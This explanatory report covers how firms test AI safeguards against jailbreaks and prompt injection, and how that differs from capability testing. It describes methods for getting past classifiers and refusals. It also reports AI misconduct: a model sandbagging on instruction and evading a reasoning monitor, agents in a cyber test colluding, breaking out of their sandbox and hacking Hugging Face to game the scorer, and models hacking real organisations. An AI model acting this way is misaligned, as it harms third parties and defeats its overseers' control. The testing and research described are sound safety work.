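# Firms that test AI safeguards, and why their work is separate from capability testing

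## Safeguards, jailbreaks and two kinds of test

Safeguard testing means attacking the protections around an AI model to find out how well they hold. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sell access to large language models, which write text and computer code on request and, working as agents, can browse the web and run programs on their own. These models also contain enough knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security to help someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore train them to refuse dangerous requests and surround them with filters, monitors and account controls. These measures are together called safeguards. A small group of companies and nonprofits tries to defeat them, under contract, for prizes or to publish the results. Measuring what the models can do is separate work, often done by different organisations.

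### One request, followed through

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a chatbot why an attempt to grow a respiratory virus keeps failing. A vaccine researcher might ask exactly the same question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests published with the model, includes this sort of troubleshooting among the kinds of help that OpenAI withholds from the general public. It also describes most of the layers of safeguards that the question would pass through. Other companies' layers differ in detail, but Timm, Struppek and colleagues observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers who host their own models usually add defences beyond the model's training.

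How much help a model gives depends first on the user's account. OpenAI gives vetted life-science organisations access to biological help that the public cannot get, and it can put an account that looks risky on a stricter setting under which the model refuses more. A new account provides little evidence of whether its user can be trusted, and criminals can take over an account that the company already trusts. OpenAI's analysis of cyberattacks describes a further problem that no identity check can solve, which is that a person can divide harmful work among accounts, sessions and products so that each step looks permissible.

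The question then goes to a misuse classifier, a separate model that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges. OpenAI's works in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns biology or computer security. If it does, a slower model reasons about how dangerous the exchange is. This reduces running costs, but a message about biology never reaches the slower model if the fast one fails to recognise the topic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes another weakness. If the classifier is a weaker model than the one it guards, an attacker may be able to hold a conversation that only the stronger model can follow.

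Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but even a model that refuses most attacks can miss some. OpenAI tested this with a fixed set of hostile prompts, which attacker models had written to get past its GPT models, and switched off the production filters. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's figure is low partly because the attackers had targeted the older models. Astra still failed to refuse about one attack in 37. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that models trained to resist a single hostile message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

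Other programs can monitor a model while it prepares its answer. Current models write out a chain of thought, a sort of working notes, before they reply. OpenAI runs one monitor that reads these notes, mainly for signs that an agent is exceeding its user's instructions. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity to guard against misuse. If the activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check has reviewed it. Such monitors help only when the danger shows up in what they read. In a test of hazardous knowledge, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that could read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model was told to deceive, the experiment bears on how far anyone can rely on written reasoning,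 not directly on the virus question.

If the AI produces an answer, the slower filter model compares it with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. A filter that judges each answer separately has trouble detecting harmful help that is split into harmless pieces, so Wang and colleagues want developers to classify whole conversations and histories of agents' actions. Filters also allow some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. About one in six unwanted requests therefore got through, though SecureBio had noted that the answers that got through on the previous model varied considerably in risk.

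The last layer acts after the model has answered. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban them. Wang and colleagues view this layer favorably. If a small share of users sends a large share of the harmful requests, banning those users removes much of the harm, and the review can be slow and expensive because nobody is waiting for a reply. But it can't take an answer back, so it offers little protection where one answer is enough to cause the harm.

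The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the usual reason for combining imperfect safeguards, a strategy known as defence in depth: if one fails, the others may still succeed. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Layering matters little for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the user can switch off the external filters and remove the trained refusals with little effort.

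### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". People disagree about what counts as one. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

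A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one, but groups set different thresholds. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattack. Anthropic's researchers set a stricter standard in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), requiring answers to all eight of their target questions in detail comparable to what an undefended model gives. No attack had met that standard after more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their system. An attack that answered seven of the eight would have passed FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret a finding of "no universal jailbreak".

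Testers care more about universal jailbreaks than about single bad answers because a harmful project usually needs many answers. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would run into one problem after another in the lab and need advice on each. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks, Xander Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. An attacker who needs a new trick for every question has to search each time, and each failed attempt adds to logs that may get the account banned. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches once and then asks freely. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested, and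 the answers these attacks extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The effort varies widely, though. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in the other.

OpenAI presents the argument that a harmful project needs many answers as a hypothesis. It fits laboratory biology better than computer security. In one of OpenAI's tests, experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the source code of a web browser and some standard tools, but no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. When an agent can do that much from one instruction, a single accepted request may be enough for the whole project. In its cyber testing, OpenAI prioritizes reusable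 jailbreaks but also tracks failures on single tasks that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

An indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. An agent that reads a web page, email or code file for a user may find and follow instructions that an outsider has hidden there, such as to send private data away, delete files or make a payment. The account check is of little use against this, since the account holder has done nothing wrong. OpenAI had Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, measure the risk with 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

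### Two questions about the same model

A capability evaluation tests what the model could do for the person with the virus question if it had no safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests how hard it would be for that person to get the help from the product on sale. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls these pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations.

A capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do in a domain, in order to judge uplift, which is how much closer the model's help would bring someone to causing harm than they could get without it. Much of the work is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through better instructions, more tools or longer running time. Two weeks of such work on the tools and instructions around one leading model raised its success rate on a set of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage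 points. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it scored 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, so the test could not show whether the model exceeded the baseline. OpenAI therefore uses a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, for its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities.

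A safeguard evaluation leaves the protections on and measures how hard it is to get past them. Timm and colleagues used the programming interfaces available to any paying customer. They tried 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random and 500 that one experienced attacker had put together. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Contractors often get more information than customers do. The four private firms that searched for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra learned at which stage the system had blocked an attempt, but still found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

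Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are in effect the same model, and Anthropic has published both kinds of finding about it. Mythos 5 is the version without safeguards. Anthropic thinks it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it was far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

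The two kinds of test need different settings as well as different versions of the model. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest available reasoning settings because most use is at those settings. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound on what the model can do.

| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
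|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A helpful-only model, or the ordinary model with a correction for refusals | The product as sold, with its filters and monitors running |
| Access needed | The developer's help, where the version is not on sale | A customer's account; contractors may also see which layer blocked them |
| People who do it | Biologists, security researchers and other specialists in the dangerous field | Experienced jailbreakers and engineers who automate attacks, with specialists to check the requests |
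| Result | A score to set against human experts or a danger threshold | The time, money or attempts that a break required, or the share of attacks that got through |
| How long it stays valid | Until the developer retrains the model or someone finds better elicitation | Until the developer changes a safeguard or someone finds a new attack |

The last row matters a lot in practice. FAR.AI announced its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) on July 29, 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported a change to the filters that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The change may not have introduced any vulnerabilities, but FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 describes a version that Anthropic no longer sells. Comparing models' safeguards is hard even when they are tested on the same day.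 *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

### The testers

Several organisations appear often in this work. Gray Swan builds automated attack tools and runs public competitions in which people try to break AI systems. Haize Labs, a start-up, automates attacks, including ones that develop over several turns of conversation. Scale AI, better known as a supplier of training data, has a red team (a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses). It also has a research lab called SEAL, which studies how to test models. FAR.AI, founded in Berkeley, California, attacks AI systems and also does research and policy work.

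Irregular, a security company, tests capabilities by measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and also develops defences. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit whose best-known method tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete unaided. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests both capabilities and safeguards.

The Institute is unusual in doing both kinds of testing, although SecureBio also worked on both for GPT-6 Astra, contributing virology questions to the capability tests and separately checking the model's refusals. OpenAI divided the rest of the outside testing by firm. Irregular measured what the model could do in a cyberattack, Gray Swan measured its resistance to prompt injection, and four red-teaming companies that OpenAI does not name looked for jailbreaks. All of them tested the same model before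 the same launch. Why did attacking safeguards become a separate business, when a company that can find unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases would seem well placed to look for flaws in a chatbot's filters?

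## Why capability results and safeguard results cannot stand in for each other

Capability results and safeguard results cannot replace each other, partly because the testers look for opposite extremes. Capability evaluators look for the best performance anyone could get out of a model, while safeguard testers look for the easiest way past its protections. Neither group can rule out having missed a better prompt or an easier attack, and either miss would make the model look safer than it is.

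### How each test goes wrong

Weak elicitation can make a capability result far too low. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.6 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 59.1% right when told to answer straight away and 92.4% when told to restate each question and reason before answering. On a set of problems about DNA cloning, the same change raised the score from 63.6% to 97.0%. Evaluators also can't rely on one good set of instructions, because none of the ten that the researchers tried in their jailbreak experiments did best more than about a fifth of the time.

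The result is also too low if the model refuses tasks or deliberately underperforms. Refusals are easier to deal with, because evaluators can see them and can ask the developer for a helpful-only model. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to spot, as OpenAI found when it told GPT-6 Astra to fail on purpose. If a model did this without being told to, its low score would look like a lack of ability.

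The result of a safeguard evaluation depends on who is attacking and how long they keep at it. Timm and colleagues measured how much skill matters. Of their 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of their 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times higher against Grok and 26 times higher against Gemini. But random and guided attacks did well in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. Random search showed fairly well where these two models were weak but greatly understated how weak they were.

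A test that finds no working attacks is harder to interpret. If three in every thousand possible attacks worked, a test of 1,000 attacks drawn independently at random would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The components that Timm and colleagues used can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so three in a thousand would mean some 300,000 working attacks.

A test also can't show whether safeguards resist methods that the testers left out. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and it found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. But according to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April 2026. OpenAI may have fixed that flaw before FAR.AI ran its test, but the choice of attacks could explain the difference just as well. A short test can also miss jailbreaks that take longer to build. Anthropic reported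 that the Institute needed hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 and days to extend it to agents, so a one-day test might have missed the version for agents.

Doubts about capability results and about safeguard results mostly call for different remedies. A developer that doubts its capability results can hire biologists or security engineers, pay for more computing and give testers a helpful-only model, but none of these steps will reveal a weakness in a filter. If it doubts its safeguard results, it can bring in more attackers, give them more time and let them adapt to what they see. Those attackers may find a jailbreak without knowing whether the answers it unlocks go beyond what a textbook contains.

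### Capability is a poor guide to resistance

In a comparison that Davies presented in a December 2025 talk, more capable models resisted attacks only a little better than less capable ones. He compared models' GPQA scores with how well the models had held up in a competition run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, in which people attacked them in many different situations. The summary published with the talk gives an R² of 0.097 (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31), which means that a straight line based on GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies recalls that when he first got into this work, people thought smarter models might understand their situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them.

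Davies credits most of the recent progress to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers. A comparison within a single model supports this view. Its safeguards withstood requests for help with biological misuse for about five hours and other harmful requests for about 10 minutes. Differences in general capability can't explain the gap, because the model was the same in both cases.

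The R² is weaker evidence than its three decimal places suggest. Davies did not say how many models were in the sample. If there were a dozen, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.75. GPQA is only one exam, and he calls it a flawed measure of capability. The data compare different models with different safeguards, so they can't show what would happen if a company made one model smarter and left its protections alone. Companies with the most capable models may spend the most on safeguards, which could explain even the faint upward trend. The R² is a good reason not to assume that a capable model is robust, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much capability helps.

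### Multiplying the two results

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Let uplift be the added chance that a harmful project succeeds if the attacker has the model's full help. Model A has an uplift of 0.8, and 2% of attack campaigns get past its safeguards. Model B has an uplift of only 0.4, but 90% of campaigns get past. Multiplying the two gives the added chance of success per campaign:

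- Model A: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016
- Model B: 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36

Model B is half as capable as the other model but more than 22 times as dangerous. Someone who had seen only the capability results would have worried about the wrong model. With only the safeguard results, they would have correctly worried about Model B, but they would have done the same if its uplift had been zero.

Errors also multiply. If the evaluators had drawn out only half of Model A's true uplift, and the attackers had found only a fifth of its true bypass rate, the estimate would be ten times too low.

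The product applies to a single campaign, but real attackers can try again. If someone ran 50 independent campaigns against Model A, the chance of getting through at least once would be 64%, and the added chance of success would rise to 0.51. The added chance from Model B can't rise above 0.40, however often the attacker tries. Model A becomes more dangerous than Model B at the 35th campaign. In practice the campaigns would not be independent, because bans and repairs make later attempts harder and lessons from earlier failures make them easier.

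Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can also switch models. Someone who tries Model A once and then falls back on Model B has an added chance of about 0.37. Even if Model A's safeguards were perfect, that chance would be 0.36. Nearly all of the risk comes from Model B, which has weaker safeguards, so a safeguard result for Model A is little help in estimating it. This does not hold if the project has a step that only Model A is capable enough to help with.

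The multiplication also ignores severity. An uplift of 0.4 towards defacing a website counts the same as an uplift of 0.4 towards starting a pandemic. A bypass rate can also count a jailbreak that yields one bad answer the same as one that yields bad answers across a whole domain. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would add some of the missing information.

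### How well a jailbroken model works

The example also assumes that a jailbroken model helps as much as a model that never had safeguards. Many attacks disguise the request or bury it in other text, which could make the answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this drop in quality.

Few people are able to judge whether instructions for a bomb are any good, so the researchers turned the problem around. They took harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and got models to refuse those. They did this with Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, by telling it to refuse the topic or by training it to. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded school mathematics problems so that they were about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's existing refusal training. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the results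 with the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that a failed attack wouldn't look like a bad answer. To make sure that the strange wording of its math problems about bombs wasn't causing the mistakes on Claude, it also used a second version of each problem, with unicorns and magic potions in place of the bombs, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

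The attacks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The medium-sized Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school problems. Under the worst attack, in which another AI rewrote the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy, which would leave about 8% of the answers right. Telling the model to ignore its instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from the attack and not from the refusals. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy fell by up to 26%, even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. The researchers found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, and the largest Llama model fared no better than the smaller ones.

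Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on newer models and came to a different conclusion about capability. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking Anthropic's deployed safeguards. Nineteen of them hide the request in a cipher. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, and kept the best score from the ten sets of instructions, since a serious attacker would do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the DNA cloning problems, on which its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

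| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | Eight kinds, mostly from academic papers | 28, mostly from experienced red-teamers |
| Questions | Mathematics and biosecurity, which the models had learned to refuse or which sounded harmful | Science, mostly biology, with no refusal to overcome |
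| Loss of accuracy | From near zero to 92%, depending on the attack | Average of 33.1% for the weakest model and 7.7% for the strongest |
| Effect of capability | None found | Stronger models lose less |

The two results on capability may both be right, because the attacks differ. Much of the improvement that Zhu and colleagues found comes from ciphers, which weaker models often can't decode. In a sample of transcripts, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79. In the earlier experiment, the most damaging attacks used another AI to rewrite the prompt. Those attacks are not among the 28, and being better at ciphers gives a model no obvious advantage against them.

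An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so the average matters less than it seems to. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest attack is an automated search method that Davies helped to develop. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Models attacked this way lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Some complicated ciphers also got past the classifier on at least half of the requests, but the models then lost about a third of their accuracy. A well-resourced attacker would therefore lose very little accuracy, while someone limited to ciphers might lose quite a lot.

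Agents are a possible exception. The researchers tried nine of the jailbreaks on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 doing open-ended biology research tasks. Its scores fell by an average of 40%, with losses for individual attacks ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers regard these results as preliminary. Agents told to work in cipher kept slipping back into plain text, which a real monitor would have noticed. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents might also do much better than someone adapting one made for chat.

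If losses of accuracy carried over directly to uplift, a tax of 92% would cut Model B's 0.36 to about 0.03, a tax of 40% would cut it to 0.22, and one of 7.7% to 0.33. Nobody has shown that they do, and both experiments used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to weaken a model unless they have tested that particular combination of model, attack and task. This conclusion carries some weight because the opposite one would have made the products of their employer, Anthropic, look safer. It also makes capability evaluations without safeguards more relevant to the product on sale, because for the strongest chat models the score is close to what a skilled jailbreaker could get.

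### Escapes during capability tests

The two kinds of test are dangerous in different ways. Safeguard testers produce working attacks on products in use, and a leak would help anyone who wanted to misuse them. Zhu and colleagues therefore left the full text of their jailbreaks out of the paper, and Timm and colleagues gave unredacted transcripts only to the companies concerned. In a cyber capability evaluation, the danger is that the model itself will attack a real system, as happened several times in July 2026.

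To estimate the most its models could do, OpenAI (2026) ran a test called ExploitGym without its production classifiers and with models that refuse cyber requests less often. In the test, agents try to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack and prove that it works by retrieving a secret string. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

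The agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's first account describes them as looking for the test's solutions, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

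METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyze much of the material in over a thousand very long transcripts. However, OpenAI later gave the same account of the motive. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

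The incident also exposed problems with the test as a measurement. Before it, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Impossible tasks limit the score, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Cheating makes it look more capable, and METR understands that the agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and received credit. Capability scores can therefore be too high as well as too low, but that is not a good reason to feel reassured about these agents' abilities.

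OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look at their own tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked outside organisations. Irregular was Anthropic's partner for the evaluations. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these tests, but the models were not helpful-only and still had their safety training.

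OpenAI (2026) then described a similar failure in tests that Irregular was running on its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The made-up name of a target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond what the test allowed.

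Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, sharply distinguishes these evaluations from his company's work. According to the introduction to his interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, released on September 24, 2026, he explains that the escapes happened during cyber capability evaluations "with the guardrails off", not during safety testing. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the distinction, but the developers' accounts mostly support it. However, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, so only some of the guardrails were off. OpenAI's agents had also already set up a message board and reached the internet in May, during training rather than during a capability evaluation.

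Leaving the classifiers on would probably make a cyber evaluation safer, but the evaluation would no longer measure the model's full capability. OpenAI has therefore focused much of its response on containment, with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. An organisation that runs such tests needs to be able to contain an agent that can break into real companies' systems, while a firm looking for jailbreaks in a chatbot does not.

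## How safety policies and governments came to ask for safeguard tests

Developers' safety policies promise specific protections if a model reaches specific capabilities. For example, a policy might require safeguards that a novice can't get past if the model can help a novice make a known pathogen. A capability evaluation tests whether the model has reached that capability. If it has, the developer must provide the protection, and a safeguard evaluation tests whether the protection works. If it hasn't, the developer can release the model without showing that its safeguards would stop anyone.

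This helps explain why capability testing came first. As late as April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and computer security. While that was true, a weak filter made little difference to the worst risks. Testing capability first also makes an underestimate of capability more harmful, because the developer then has no reason to test the safeguards. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason before it answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

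### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known threat. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development too.

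OpenAI covers the two parts of the promise in separate reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, run at its highest settings. OpenAI treats these results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find better ways to elicit them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each one to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation on release, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and the company's board can reverse it.

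OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. These claims need different evidence. For the first, OpenAI suggests measuring how often attackers succeed relative to the resources they spend. For the second, it suggests measuring how reliably monitors detect misuse and how quickly staff can fix a new jailbreak.

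OpenAI used to check its safeguards by running its capability evaluations again on the protected model. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" in the framework's change log and replaces it with tests of each safeguard. The questions in capability evaluations are open requests for information. If the protected model scores badly because it refuses them, that shows only that the safeguards stop people who don't try to get around them.

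GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach a Critical threshold. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

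OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards and tested them again. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, and then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The framework sets no numerical threshold for sufficient safeguards, so an outsider can't tell from the 91.5% whether Astra passed, particularly since the model's refusals are only one layer of protection.

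The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Delaying parts of the work falls short of that commitment, unless OpenAI had already specified those safeguards by then. The wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

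### Anthropic's looser promise

OpenAI acknowledges that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's policy. Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports in October 2024, along with a rule that any publicly available system above the relevant threshold had to pass intensive red-teaming. The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter about the consequences of failure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

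Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The version of July 8, 2026 separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do. Safeguard requirements that depend on a model's capabilities still appear, but mainly in the industry part. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should present a strong case that the safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". If the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably.

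Anthropic expects to meet the first of these standards but doesn't guarantee it. For its own models, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones, including red-teaming, bug bounties, and classifiers no weaker than its original Constitutional Classifiers. It doesn't promise more because it believes that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

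This argument has some merit, since a promise to pause unilaterally is hard to keep and might achieve little. But the old rule set a definite consequence for inadequate safeguards, while the new one mostly leaves the consequence to the judgement of the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic has also replaced the two reports with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk. The advantage is that someone must consider the capability and safeguard results together.

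Both companies leave themselves a good deal of choice about outsiders:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside capability tests | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | Risk Reports include them "as appropriate" |
| Outside attacks on safeguards | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available, particularly above High | Bug bounties are part of the protections that Anthropic plans to maintain |
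| Outside review of the safety argument | The Safety Advisory Group may ask for it | Required if a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |

The only firm requirement is therefore that someone review a document. Anthropic wants these reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but doesn't ask them to know how to break a classifier. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. In practice, both companies do more than their policies require. OpenAI, for example, hired four red-teaming firms to attack Astra.

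### From attacks to an estimate of risk

A developer that has paid for attacks still has to decide what the results mean. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, offers a procedure for this in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, including who the attacker is and what harm they are after.
2. Describe the safeguards that are supposed to prevent it.
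3. Gather evidence that they work, above all by having a red team attack them.
4. Plan how to keep checking after release, when many more people can look for weaknesses.
5. Argue from all of this that the protection is sufficient.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps for an imaginary developer. Davies and two of his colleagues at the Institute co-wrote it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, capability evaluations have shown that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is too weak to help an attacker. The attacker is a novice who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends at least two weeks on the attempt.

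Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm, and a red team tries to get them answered. Some of the red team are contractors, whom the developer hires for their skill at getting past safeguards. They receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of risk they reveal, and the developer drops anyone who does much worse than the rest. The others are members of the public in a bug bounty programme, who earn money only for requests they get answered. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer or stand to gain much from the release, since that would give them a reason not to try hard.

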